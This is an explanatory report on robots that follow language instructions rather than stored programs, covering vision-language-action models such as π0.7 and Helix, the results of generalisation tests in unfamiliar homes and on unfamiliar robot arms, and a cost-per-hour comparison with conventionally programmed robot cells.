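# General-purpose robots that are instructed rather than programmed: deployment and oversight

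## How does instructing a robot differ from programming it?

An industrial robot consists of one or more motorised arms that a computer can move in different ways for different jobs. Factories use these robots to weld, paint, pack, load machines and move parts. For most of their history, someone has had to work out for each job which positions the arm passes through, the order of the steps and what happens when a part is missing. This work is called per-task programming, which includes teaching and configuring a robot as well as writing code for it.

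Some newer robots take an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the plates in the cabinet", and generate their motions from what their cameras show at that moment. They run on a robot foundation model, a large neural network pretrained on broad data and used to control robots across many tasks. Most of what follows concerns one kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a text instruction into robot actions. Google DeepMind's RT-2 established the approach in 2023.

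### Commissioning a conventional cell

Under ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), a robot arm on its own is partly completed machinery, which an integrator must build into a complete system for a specific application. The *Technical Manual* of OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, defines an integrator as the business that takes responsibility for designing, fabricating and integrating the robot and the equipment around it for a particular application. The integrator may be a contractor, the robot's manufacturer or the factory itself. The finished arrangement of arm, gripper, conveyor, sensors and fencing is called a robot cell.

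The integrator starts by establishing which parts arrive, where and how fast, and who else works nearby. The programmer then teaches the robot, which OSHA defines as generating and storing a series of positions by moving the arm along the intended path. Using a portable control device called a teach pendant, the programmer drives the arm to a point, stores it as a waypoint and goes on to the next. Because programmers often stand within the arm's reach, the arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the programmer holds a switch in its middle position. Releasing the switch or squeezing it harder stops the arm.

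Recording waypoints this way has been the standard method for decades, according to *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026), and it requires expertise in the particular robot model, presence at the machine and, when a part needs many waypoints, a lot of patience. Offline programming and skill-based programming are quicker. In offline programming, as *KiloBot* (2024) describes it, software generates the movements from three-dimensional design data, and the robot receives them after the user has verified them in a simulator. *Programming of Skill-based Robots* (2024) presents a system in which the programmer picks ready-made skills from a library and fills in their parameters from a drawing of the product. All three methods produce a stored program for a known job.

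Waypoints need logic to connect them. The commands listed in Universal Robots' *Software Handbook PolyScope X* (2026) include joint move, linear move, if, else, loop, wait and halt. A separate industrial computer, the programmable logic controller (PLC), commonly coordinates the robot with the conveyors and sensors around it. *SemaPLC* (2026) estimates from its authors' own engineering practice that PLC programming and debugging for a typical custom project takes about one person-month. It also reports that AI agents cut PLC development time by 45% on average in its authors' internal projects. Using AI this way differs from instructing a robot, because the agent helps to write code that an engineer can read before anything moves.

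Before commissioning, the integrator must also see to it that a documented risk assessment exists. OSHA describes a team that lists the tasks people will perform around the robot, the hazards of each task and the measures against each hazard, after which every member signs. Two cells with identical equipment still need separate assessments, since they may handle different parts along different paths, and one may stand beside a wall where the other stands beside a walkway. A validation then goes through the assessment itself, the electrical and mechanical drawings, the manuals, the settings of the safety functions and the tests of the sensors. Before the first startup the integrator runs a site acceptance test, and the customer verifies it. Later on, the company can compare checksums of the safety settings to find out whether anyone has altered them. (OSHA's manual follows a US standard of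 2012. The trade association A3 has since issued the 2025 revision, which adopts the ISO text.)

The procedure depends on a programmed robot moving predictably, which OSHA notes it does as long as the items and surroundings stay constant. In practice, workers still get surprised, because programs are complex and some movements occur only rarely. But even a rare movement is in the program from the start, so someone could have found it there before it happened.

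### What a vision-language-action model computes

A VLA contains no stored path. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes three components that modern VLAs share. The numbers below are for one current example, the model that *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) presents for the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

An image encoder turns each camera picture into a sequence of vectors, one for each patch of the image. Developers usually use an encoder already trained on a very large number of captioned pictures, so its vectors correspond to concepts that language also expresses. π0.7 accepts up to four camera views, each with up to six earlier frames spaced a second apart.

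The image vectors go into the language backbone, a large transformer of the type that chatbots use, along with the words of the instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints. The backbone relates these inputs to one another, for example by linking the word "mug" to the patch of the picture that shows the mug. The backbone of π0.7 has about four billion parameters.

The action decoder then converts the result into motor commands. RT-2 divided each dimension of movement into 256 bins and produced the bin numbers one at a time, as a chatbot produces words, which becomes slow when a robot has many joints. Other decoders predict the numbers directly in one pass, but a known weakness of this method is that it can average different demonstrations. If half of the human demonstrators reached around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average reaches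 straight into the bottle. Diffusion and flow-matching decoders avoid this by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step into one of the several plausible motions in the data. π0.7 uses an 860-million-parameter flow-matching decoder with five refinement steps.

The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted at once. In π0.7, a chunk has 50 steps, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new prediction. On most of the company's robots, which run at 50 steps per second, the model predicts one second ahead and the robot acts on 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of that prediction.

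In mathematical terms the whole network is a policy, a function from what the robot observes, and its instruction, to its next actions. Strictly it is a probability distribution:

π(a | o, ℓ; θ)

Here *a* is the action chunk, *o* the recent observations (images and joint positions), *ℓ* the instruction and *θ* the network's parameters (weights). The formula gives the probability of each possible chunk, given the observations and the instruction. A decoder that starts from random numbers draws a sample from this distribution, so the same observations and instruction can produce somewhat different motions.

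Developers find *θ* mainly by imitation. People demonstrate tasks, usually by teleoperation, which is control of the robot at a distance, and each recording carries a text label. Training then minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log π(a | o, ℓ; θ)

where the sum runs over the recorded moments and *a* is what the demonstrator did next. If the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of one half, that moment adds about 0.7 to the loss. At a probability of one in a hundred it adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights until the recorded behaviour becomes likely. (A flow-matching decoder optimises an approximation to this quantity.)

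The sum does not measure whether the robot finished the job or knocked something over on the way. These outcomes affect training only through the recordings people chose to include and the labels they gave them. Ai and colleagues deliberately train on clumsy and failed episodes as well as good ones, and label each episode with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and marks where the robot made a mistake. At run time, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In their laundry-folding experiment, the version trained with labels kept improving as they added lower-quality recordings, while a version without them could get worse. The instruction to such a robot can therefore include settings that somebody has chosen, in addition to the sentence a user types.

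### The slow network and the fast one

A network with billions of parameters is too slow to run for every motor command. Many designs therefore divide the work between a slow part, which interprets the scene and the request, and a fast part, which moves the joints. One example is *Helix*, a VLA that the humanoid-robot company Figure announced in February 2025. Its slow network has seven billion parameters and runs 7 to 9 times a second. It condenses the task-relevant information from the camera image, the robot's state and the instruction into a single vector. The fast network has 80 million parameters. It uses the latest vector and fresh images to set targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. It sends 22 to 29 commands for each update from the slow network, so it can correct a slipping grip while the slow network is still processing an older image. Figure imitated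 this lag during training by offsetting the two networks' inputs in time.

Figure trained Helix's two networks together, using errors in the fast network's movements to adjust the slow one. The vector passed between them came to hold whatever reduced those errors, in a code learned during training rather than in words. It is therefore slightly imprecise to say of Helix, as is common for this arrangement, that the slow model chooses subtasks and the fast model carries them out. Physical Intelligence does put the subtask into words. A high-level policy produces text such as "open the fridge door", a second model generates an image of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, and the VLA receives both. The second model generates a new image with each new subtask, or after four seconds.

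For anyone who has to oversee the robot, I would count this difference as larger than the difference in speeds, 

because a supervisor can read a log of subtasks and cannot read a log of vectors. Even the words leave most of the motion open, though. As Ai and colleagues point out, "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version of Helix that adds a third network beneath the other two. This network runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact. It learned in simulation to track recorded human movement, and Figure says it replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. An engineer investigating a fall could have searched that code.

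### Three meanings of "no per-task programming"

Developers say that general-purpose robots don't need to be programmed for each new task. This claim can refer to three ways of getting a robot to do a new task, which require very different amounts of human work.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on data from a particular task or site. Nobody stores waypoints, but people have to teleoperate the robot through the job repeatedly and sort and label the recordings, and an engineer has to run the training and test the result. Figure, arguing for its own alternative, said that earlier methods required either hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations for a single new behaviour. A pretrained model should need fewer demonstrations, since it does not start from nothing. Teleoperation also takes skill. The ten operators whom Ai and colleagues recruited for one comparison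 had on average 375 hours of practice.

Coaching means guiding the robot through a new task with step-by-step spoken or written instructions. Ai and colleagues wanted π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had no robot recordings. They say that asking for the whole task at once would not work, because such jobs have several stages and take up to five minutes. So a person talked the robot through it: grasp the handle, open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the fryer. The team then used these transcripts to train a high-level policy that issues the same kind of steps by itself. Across five tasks, the robot using this policy roughly matched the coached one. This required no teleoperation, but a person had to watch the robot and break the job into steps the model could follow, and an engineer had to do a training run afterwards. The appliances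 were also not entirely new to the model, since similar ones appeared in its videos of people and in outside datasets.

In zero-shot instruction, the robot gets only a request in words, and its model has no training data from the new task, place or robot. It matters a great deal which of these is new. When π0.7 presses the plunger of a French press or wipes a pair of headphones on request, the task is new because nobody collected robot data for it. When it folds a shirt on a large industrial arm, the combination of task and robot is new, because the model had plenty of folding data from smaller arms but none from this one. When Helix picks up household items that were not in its training data, only the objects are new, since it was already trained to pick things up. People still have to word the request, provide a robot with the right reach and gripper, and check what it did.

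Ai and colleagues use "out of the box" to describe making espresso and folding laundry without task-specific training after the main training. But the main training data already included people demonstrating both tasks.

Instructing a robot removes the need to program waypoints, but someone still has to bolt down the arm, choose the gripper, connect the conveyor and put up the guards, so those integration costs remain.

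### From the shelf to the conveyor

Suppose a warehouse robot has to move boxes, bottles and soft bags from a shelf onto a conveyor.

If every item always sat in its own slot, the conventional program would be short. *Advanced UR*, a robotics laboratory's exercise page for Universal Robots arms, suggests a routine for a single pick: go to a waypoint above the workpiece, close the gripper, find the height by descending slowly until it touches something, back off by a centimetre, open the gripper, move into position and take hold. For the shelf, an integrator would store an approach point for each slot and a release point over the belt. The program would loop through the slots, wait for a signal that the belt has room, and skip to the next slot if the gripper closes on nothing. An interlock would stop the arm whenever someone opened the gate.

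When items are mixed, a bag may lie where a box stood yesterday, and movements generated offline cannot adapt to objects that the robot must first perceive. *KiloBot* addresses this limitation by adding a camera, software that locates the objects, and a planner that computes a path for each pick. A conventional cell of this type therefore also computes some of its motions during the run, so the line between programmed and instructed robots is less sharp than the usual contrast suggests. But engineers wrote the rules that lead from a detected object to a movement, such as what counts as an item, where the gripper may take hold, and how much clearance to leave. A reviewer can read those rules, even if the object detector is itself a trained network. An unfamiliar kind of package may need a new rule.

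A worker instructs a VLA by typing a request such as "move everything on the shelf to the conveyor". In a system built like π0.7, the high-level policy might turn this into "pick up the blue box". The action decoder produces 50 steps of arm movement, the robot executes 15 or 25 of them, and the model predicts again from new pictures, so if a bag sags in the gripper, the next prediction takes that into account. Nobody specifies which item goes first, where to grip a bag or how high to lift a bottle over the edge of the shelf. If the request alone gives poor results, the worker can try coaching ("hold the bag by its top edge"). If that doesn't help, the site can record demonstrations and fine-tune the model on them.

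Now suppose that a safety engineer has an afternoon with each system before its first run.

| What the engineer can examine | Programmed cell | Instructed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the arm | Stored waypoints, or the planner's rules; a simulation or a slow trial run | No path yet |
| Decisions | If, loop and wait commands; PLC code | Model weights and one sentence |
| Origin of the behaviour | The integrator's task description and list of items | The training data, if the developer discloses them |
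| Evidence that it works | Acceptance test of this job on this site | Test results, possibly from other items, sites or tasks |
| Protection around the robot | Interlocks, guards, speed and space limits | The same, where the site installs them |

The last row matters because an instructed robot can stand behind the same fence as any other. The difficulty is in the rows above it. The engineer can open the file of weights, but it holds billions of numbers and no entry for bags. Test results are more useful, to the extent that they cover the items and requests the robot will actually encounter. A worker can also change the job the next morning by typing a different sentence. The weights and safety settings would stay the same, so a checksum comparison would not detect the change. It is also not obvious when a new sentence amounts to a new application that needs its own risk assessment.

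The engineer could also photograph the shelf, feed the picture to the model and look at the actions it outputs. Those actions would cover about one second. What the robot does next depends on how the first box moved, whether the bag behind it slid forward and what the cameras then picked up. The worker's sentence describes the goal of an empty shelf and a loaded belt, and the model generates the motions to reach it only as the robot runs.

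## How well do robots perform tasks they were not trained for?

A robot generalises when it copes with something that was missing from its training data. Nobody can tell from a VLA's weights how well it will generalise, so developers leave something out of the training data, test the robot on it and count the successes. They can leave out the place, the objects, the robot's body or the task, and a good result on one of these does not imply a good result on another. For example, a robot that can make beds in unfamiliar bedrooms may be unable to lay a table.

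Published percentages can also be either task-progress scores, which give partial credit, or success rates, which count only finished tasks. For loading an air fryer, Ai and colleagues give one point each for opening the fryer, picking up a sweet potato, placing it inside and closing the fryer. A robot that opens the fryer and picks up the potato but then drops it on the floor gets a task-progress score of 50%, while the success rate counts the attempt as a failure.

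### Unfamiliar homes and objects

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) presented generalisation as a bigger problem for robotics than agility or dexterity, since no two homes have the same things in the same places. Its model tidied bedrooms and made beds in homes outside its training data. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a task-by-task review for the research institute Epoch AI, report that π0.5 learned from about 104 homes and did almost as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes themselves. The robot still failed a lot and often needed more than one try. But because the comparison model did only slightly better in familiar homes, most of π0.5's failures must have had some cause other than the unfamiliar room.

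Its successor π0.7 was tested in 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each scenario, a person gave it three to six instructions in a row, such as to rearrange items or clean up a spill. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 followed a high percentage of the instructions, well above the percentages for π0.5 and π0.6. However, six rooms are a small sample.

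Figure ran a larger test in September 2026 with a new model, Helix 2.5. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was "doing tasks without any new training" there. That phrase could mislead. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* points out that the robots had already received task-specific training elsewhere. Figure had fine-tuned the model to collect toys from a living room, fold towels and make beds, so only the homes and the objects in them were new.

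The protocol, described in Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), was strict by the standards of the field. Figure set the test objects aside before the experiments, and an AI model checked, with human review, that none of them appeared in the data for the three tasks. Figure used one fixed version of the network per task in all 30 homes. The robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the four corners lay within an inch of one another. It had to make a bed with the pillows and both duvet corners in the top third and the fabric smooth. Figure gave no partial credit and counted an attempt as a failure if a person stepped in for safety.

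The robot completed its task in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, gives completion rates of 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys.

The low figure for toys partly reflects the length of the job. If a robot handles each toy correctly 94% of the time, and a mistake with one toy does not affect the next, it will clear a floor of 14 toys in about 42% of attempts (0.94¹⁴). The robot may therefore be quite good with any single toy but still often fail to clear the whole floor. Most household jobs likewise have many steps.

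Figure credits the result to Index, its collection of videos of everyday human behaviour, which participants record with a phone app and wearable cameras. To isolate the effect of Index, the company trained two policies on the same task data with the same architecture and settings. One had first trained on Index, and the other started from random weights. In blind evaluations, the policy without Index succeeded in 9% of attempts, although Леви reports 8.3%.

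So pretraining on human behaviour was far better than starting from random weights. But most developers start from a vision-language model that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, as Figure did with the earlier Helix 02. The experiment didn't include a policy that started this way, so it doesn't show whether videos of people are a better starting point than a vision-language model.

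The comparison with Helix 02 may matter more to people who install robots. Helix 02 depended on data from the places where the robot would later work, while Helix 2.5 did not and needed half as much task-specific data, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The same report describes the videos Figure released. In one, the robot misses the last object on the floor, changes its angle and tries again without help. In another, it folds four towels with almost no errors but takes more than five minutes.

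All of these numbers come from Figure, which chose the homes, the tasks and the pass marks. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have not been independently peer reviewed. But Figure fixed the grading rules in advance, which makes the results more credible than a demonstration video. The company cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

Robots handle new objects better than new homes when they only have to pick the objects up. Figure claimed in 2025 that the first Helix could handle thousands of items it had never encountered. Rivière and Denain find that warehouse robots reliably pick thousands of types of object, because the site is stable and its owner can design it around the robot. Less is known about familiar objects in an unfamiliar state. Developers have not tested whether a robot that loads a dishwasher can still do so when the machine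 is nearly full or food has dried onto the plates. A shoe-lacing robot from Google DeepMind gives some idea of how much performance can drop. It succeeded in 70% of attempts at an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, and in 40% at a messy version after 3,000.

### Folding shirts with the wrong arms

Moving a skill to a new robot body takes more than copying the motion, because the joint movements that fold a shirt on a small, light arm would send a long industrial arm to the wrong place. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on a series of such transfers, each harder than the one before.

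The training data for setting a table came from several kinds of robot, and π0.7 and its predecessors all did well. For placing a pouch in a backpack and nesting plastic containers, all the data came from a pair of UR5e industrial arms, and the test used a smaller two-armed robot. π0.5 did badly on these tasks, while π0.6 and π0.7 still did well. For putting shirts in a grocery bag, the data came from the smaller robot, and the test used a single UR5e. The smaller robot had held the bag open with one arm and inserted the shirts with the other. The UR5e is taller, and under π0.7 it lifted each shirt in from above with its one arm. π0.7 did much better than the older models on this task.

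Folding a shirt needs more precise grasps, and this test used a pair of UR5e arms, which are heavy and hard to teleoperate. π0.7 had no folding data from them. For comparison, the team had ten experienced operators attempt the same task. They had practised on the small robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, starting with the shirt flat on the table. An attempt succeeded only if it earned full marks for both the folds and the neatness of the final shape.

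The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and the robot in 80%. The operators scored somewhat higher on task progress, at 90.9% against 85.6%. Their actual number of attempts must have differed a little from the planned 30, since 24 successes out of 30 would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%. Ai and colleagues do not give the robot's number of attempts. With samples this small, nearly equal percentages are weak evidence of equal skill.

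The operators whose performance the robot matched were steering unfamiliar arms from a distance, which is much harder than folding a shirt by hand. The result suggests that π0.7 moved the skill to the new arms about as well as experienced operators did in their first few tries. This is still impressive, and it is useful because a company could collect demonstrations on cheap, light arms and run the trained model on heavy ones.

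People operating the small robots often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth vertically, which suits how those arms reach over the table. It may have learned this kind of grip from other UR5e tasks in its training data.

Training data can also be collected without a robot. For *RDT2*, a model presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, people recorded more than 10,000 hours of household manipulation with a hand-held device. The model is meant to control different robot arms without new training for each.

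Learning from videos of people is the most extreme case, since the body in the data is not a robot. Figure's *Project Go-Big* argues that humanoids have an advantage here because their viewpoint and joints resemble a person's. Physical Intelligence examined how its networks represented videos of people and recordings of robots. With little or no pretraining on robot data, the two representations were very different. They became similar as the robot data grew in quantity and variety, although the videos of people stayed the same. Physical Intelligence trained on robot data first and added human videos during fine-tuning, whereas Figure trained Helix 2.5 on human videos first. Both companies report transfer from people to robots, but they used different machines and tasks, so their results don't show which order works better.

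A robot's body can also change while it is working. Rivière and Denain report that Skild AI's model adapts to jammed motors and missing limbs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 kept performing its tasks when people physically disturbed the robot.

### The air fryer

A robot has to get a new task from its prompt. In π0.7, the prompt can include the request, subtask text, speed and quality labels, and generated pictures of the next few seconds (subgoal images). Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of the prompt during training, so the model learned to work with whatever parts it gets. Only a quarter of the training examples had subgoal images, and 15% had no labels for speed, quality or mistakes.

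Subgoal images help with unfamiliar requests because the model that produces them began as an image generator trained on web data, so it can generate an image of an outcome that no robot has recorded. The VLA then only has to find the movement that leads from the current image to the generated one.

Besides pressing the French press, the robot scooped rice into a cooker and spun a desk fan in response to plain requests. Subgoal images made little difference to these short tasks. Across the paper's experiments, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it was trained on, and 60% to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

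Ai and colleagues also asked π0.7 to do the opposite of what its training data showed. A robot that has always put dishes in one bin and rubbish in another tends to keep doing so whatever anyone tells it. When asked to put the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the dish bin, π0.7 followed the request far better than earlier models. It could move food from a microwave to a fridge, when the team had only collected data on the reverse, only with the help of subgoal images.

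Loading the air fryer is a longer job, so the team used coaching. Given only the one-sentence request, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task, according to the company's post by Ai and colleagues. It did much better with coaching. Coaching did not solve the problem for the older models, which could not follow the individual steps well enough.

### Combining skills or recalling them

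Ai and colleagues describe the air fryer result as an early sign of compositional generalisation, which means combining known skills in a new way. Another possibility is that the robot's training data already included air fryers. After a long search, the team found two recordings from a home in which a robot closes an air fryer, one of them labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer". They also found related data in DROID, a public collection of recordings from another type of arm. The language backbone had probably also been trained on pictures and text from the web that included air fryers.

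Simple replay cannot explain what the robot did. The two recordings look quite different from its behaviour in the experiment, and an example of closing a fryer doesn't show how to fill one. The vertical grip on the shirt and the trip from the microwave to the fridge also differ from the recorded examples of those tasks.

To test how much variety in the data matters, one team retrained its model without the fifth of its robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, then did the same with a random fifth. The model without the varied data did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks. This may be because variety teaches a model to combine skills, but the result fits equally well with the model recalling similar tasks from training, since the most varied fifth is the most likely to contain a task close to the test task. A more direct test would remove every recording of an air fryer, retrain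 the model and repeat the experiment.

In the coached runs, a person worked out the order of the steps, and in the later runs without a coach, the high-level policy had learned the order from that person. π0.7 carried out each step on an unfamiliar appliance, such as finding the handle and pulling it the right way. It did not finish the task when it had to work out the whole sequence from one sentence. An ordinary language model might be able to supply the sequence, since it can already list the steps for using an air fryer. Rivière and Denain expect such models to take on more of the planning, and Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help the robots track their progress through a task.

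Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they often cannot tell which tasks are new to a model with so much training data. They argue that remixing old skills is the essence of compositional generalisation and that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is truly new. They are right about a user who only wants a potato cooked, but it matters more to someone who has to predict whether the robot will manage tomorrow's request. The robot's success depends on what similar material happens to be in the training data, and even the developer needed a long search to find two relevant recordings.

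### What has changed since February 2026

Rivière and Denain called transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck. In most of the demonstrations they reviewed, developers had fine-tuned the robot for a particular task and setting, and they advised readers not to assume transfer unless someone had shown it. π0.7 came out two months after their review, and Helix 2.5 followed in September. The table compares the two models' results with the review's assessments.

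| Task | Assessment in February 2026 | Results since from π0.7 and Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Validated in the lab, with some transfer to new homes and items | Shirts on arms with no folding data, 80%; towels in new homes, 62% |
| Tidy a room and make a bed | Validated in the lab; only Physical Intelligence had shown new homes | Toys, 40%, and beds, 67%, in 30 new homes |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits; no robot had taken a bag out of an indoor bin | π0.7 removes the bag and fits a new one, after training on the task |
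| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits; little use of appliances other than dishwashers | Air fryer and toaster oven, with coaching |
| Cook simple meals | Early research; no robot had learned new recipes from a few examples | Slicing and peeling vegetables, after training; new recipes not tested |
| Connect cables inside a computer, insert small objects | Significant limits | Not tested |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Early research | Not tested |

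One of the review's general findings needs qualification. In February, developers still had to fine-tune a model on each hard task for the best performance. A single version of π0.7 now matches the fine-tuned specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and is faster at some of them. But much of the task-specific work had been done earlier, because π0.7's training data included recordings of those specialist models at work, and it did worse without such recordings.

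The main finding, that robots are less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, has held up better. The warehouse robots in the review pick items with over 99% reliability, and a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 identical napkins in a day with 99.4% success. In both cases, the developers knew the task and objects in advance. The best results with unfamiliar homes, robot bodies or tasks range from about 40% to 80%. The size of the gap is approximate because the numbers come from different robots and different standards for success, but better scoring would not eliminate it.

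For most other developers, the review found skills but no evidence that they transfer to new situations. Skild AI's robot put wireless earphones into their charging case, but the company did not show it with other objects or in other places. Tesla's Optimus dropped a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin inside a training warehouse. Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged and unplugged cables on the front of a computer, where the sockets were easy to reach. Market Business News reports that 1X's home robot, NEO, will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can book a remote human operator for unfamiliar or complicated jobs.

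### Does dexterity need a sense of touch?

Much of what remains on the list involves connectors, keys and small parts, and some roboticists doubt that current training data can teach robots to handle them. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the vacuum-robot maker iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that human dexterity depends on touch, and that companies training humanoids on videos of people are not collecting any touch data. A video of a hand turning a key does not record the resistance that lets the person feel that the key is seated, so if Brooks is right, more hours of video will not help.

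Developers can point to tasks that robots already do without touch sensing. π0.7 makes espresso and folds shirts using only camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Another Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door and a lockbox with keys, although the person who set that challenge called it extremely hard without force sensing. Pretraining on videos made such a large difference to Helix 2.5 that it counts against the strongest version of Brooks's claim. But toys, towels and duvets can be handled imprecisely, and a folded towel can be off by half an inch and still pass Figure's test, while a key that far off would not enter a lock.

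Figure's own design partly fits Brooks's position. Helix 02 takes touch as an input, alongside vision and the robot's sense of its own posture, so the robot can learn from contact during its own training runs even though the Index videos contain no touch data.

The demonstration with keys is weaker evidence than it first appears. The robot was about five times slower than a person, and it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain infer that the company had trained it on those locks. Reliability averaged around 52% across the set of challenges that included the keys. These results suggest that a robot can learn a known lock by sight. But Brooks's argument is about dexterity in general, and a fair test of it would use a key and a lock that the robot had never handled. Rivière and Denain's small-object task has this requirement, and they found no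 robot that had done it.

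## Does instruction in place of programming speed up the adoption of robots?

Robot arms have been general-purpose machines for decades. The International Federation of Robotics, the trade body that compiles the industry's statistics, defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" (*117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application*, 2026). But most arms do a single job for years, because moving one to a new job means paying for the engineering again.

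The economic argument for instruction starts from this cost. A carmaker can spread the cost of engineering one cell over years of identical door panels. A workshop that makes a few hundred brackets before switching to another product would have to recover it from those brackets alone, so people still do the work by hand. If a typed request and an afternoon of checking could replace the engineering, adding a task would cost little, and robots would make economic sense for short runs and small firms.

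Companies that sell such robots argue that replacing programming with instruction speeds up adoption. Skild AI presents its model as a way to avoid the extensive engineering that robots need before they can switch processes, according to The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, aims its humanoid AIR at manual tasks that change too often for conventional robots. The argument holds only if programming makes up much of the setup cost and the wages of people who help the robot don't cancel out the saving.

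### What a robot cell costs

The robot arm accounts for less than half of the total cost. Lanpdt's *Industrial Robot Integration*, a vendor's guide, lists the typical costs below, which exclude installation and commissioning. The last column is this report's estimate of what would change if the customer instructed the robot instead of having it programmed.

| Item | Share of cell cost | Typical spend | Effect of instruction |
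|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm and controller | 25–35% | $35,000–$90,000 | None |
| Gripper and other tooling | 10–20% | $8,000–$45,000 | None, unless one hand suits every task |
| Fixtures and part feeders | 10–20% | $10,000–$50,000 | Lower, if the robot can find loose parts by camera |
| Fences, scanners, emergency stops | 8–15% | $7,000–$35,000 | None |
| PLC, operator screens, data links | 10–15% | $12,000–$40,000 | Somewhat lower |

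These figures come from one vendor and the ranges are wide, but industry totals are roughly consistent with them. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Divided by the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024, that is about $31,000 per robot, slightly below the low end of Lanpdt's range for an arm. The Robot Report also mentions costs that buyers may not expect, such as backup power units.

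Instruction would therefore affect perhaps a quarter or a third of the cost of a first cell, plus the programming hours in commissioning. The proportion is larger for each later job, because the factory already owns the arm and the fence and pays again only for the tooling, the fixtures and the program. This makes the case for instruction much stronger for a robot that changes jobs than for one that a factory installs once.

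Commissioning time is harder to establish. *Time and Money*, an article on the trade site Engineering.com, notes that most projects involve a contracted integrator and calls the timelines "hazy". *SemaPLC*'s estimate of a person-month covers only the PLC work. Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?* names two suppliers whose arms can be working within a day. That presumably applies to simple jobs with little equipment around the arm.

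The one-day arm shows that there are ways other than instruction to make robots easier to adopt. Inbolt also suggests redesigning the product so that a simpler robot can handle it. Renting removes the upfront cost, and the International Federation of Robotics' *Service robots see global growth boom* (2025) reports that more and more companies are renting service robots. If small firms start to buy robots in large numbers, better language models may be only a small part of the reason.

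### Cost per working hour

A simple model shows when instruction pays. The cost of one hour of robot work on a job is

C = S/H + r + n × m × w

Here *S* is the cost of setting the robot up for the job, and *H* is the number of hours the robot then spends on that job. The robot itself costs *r* per hour, including maintenance and power. A person must step in *n* times per hour (the intervention rate), each intervention takes *m* minutes, and the person's wage is *w* per minute.

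This example uses assumed inputs to compare one job that lasts 10,000 hours, about five years on a single shift, with twenty jobs of 500 hours each. Setup costs $50,000 per job for a programmed robot, which is within Lanpdt's combined range for tooling, fixtures and controls. It costs $5,000 for an instructed robot, roughly a month of an operator's wages, because Embodied AI says that AIR starts each job under an operator's control and typically learns it within a month. Either robot costs $10 an hour to own and run. The programmed robot needs five minutes of help every five hours, while the instructed robot needs two minutes of help six times an hour. A worker earns $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute, and could do the job by hand at the same speed as the robot.

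| Cost per working hour | Setup | Robot | Help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed, one long job | $5.00 | $10.00 | $0.50 | $15.50 |
| Instructed, one long job | $0.50 | $10.00 | $6.00 | $16.50 |
| Programmed, twenty short jobs | $100.00 | $10.00 | $0.50 | $110.50 |
| Instructed, twenty short jobs | $10.00 | $10.00 | $6.00 | $26.00 |
| A person, either case | – | – | – | $30.00 |

Programming is slightly cheaper on the long job. On the short ones, a programmed robot costs almost four times as much as a person, so nobody would build it, while the instructed robot costs $4 less than the person. With these inputs, programming is cheaper for any job longer than about 8,200 hours.

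### When help costs more than it saves

On the short jobs, setup and hardware for the instructed robot cost $20 an hour. That leaves $10 before the robot costs as much as the worker, which is enough for 20 minutes of help, or ten interventions. If someone had to help for the whole of every hour, the robot would cost $50 an hour. This is less than half the cost of the programmed robot but still a waste of money, because the helper could do the job instead. On short jobs, the alternative to an instructed robot is usually a person doing the work, not the programmed robot that vendors like to compare it with.

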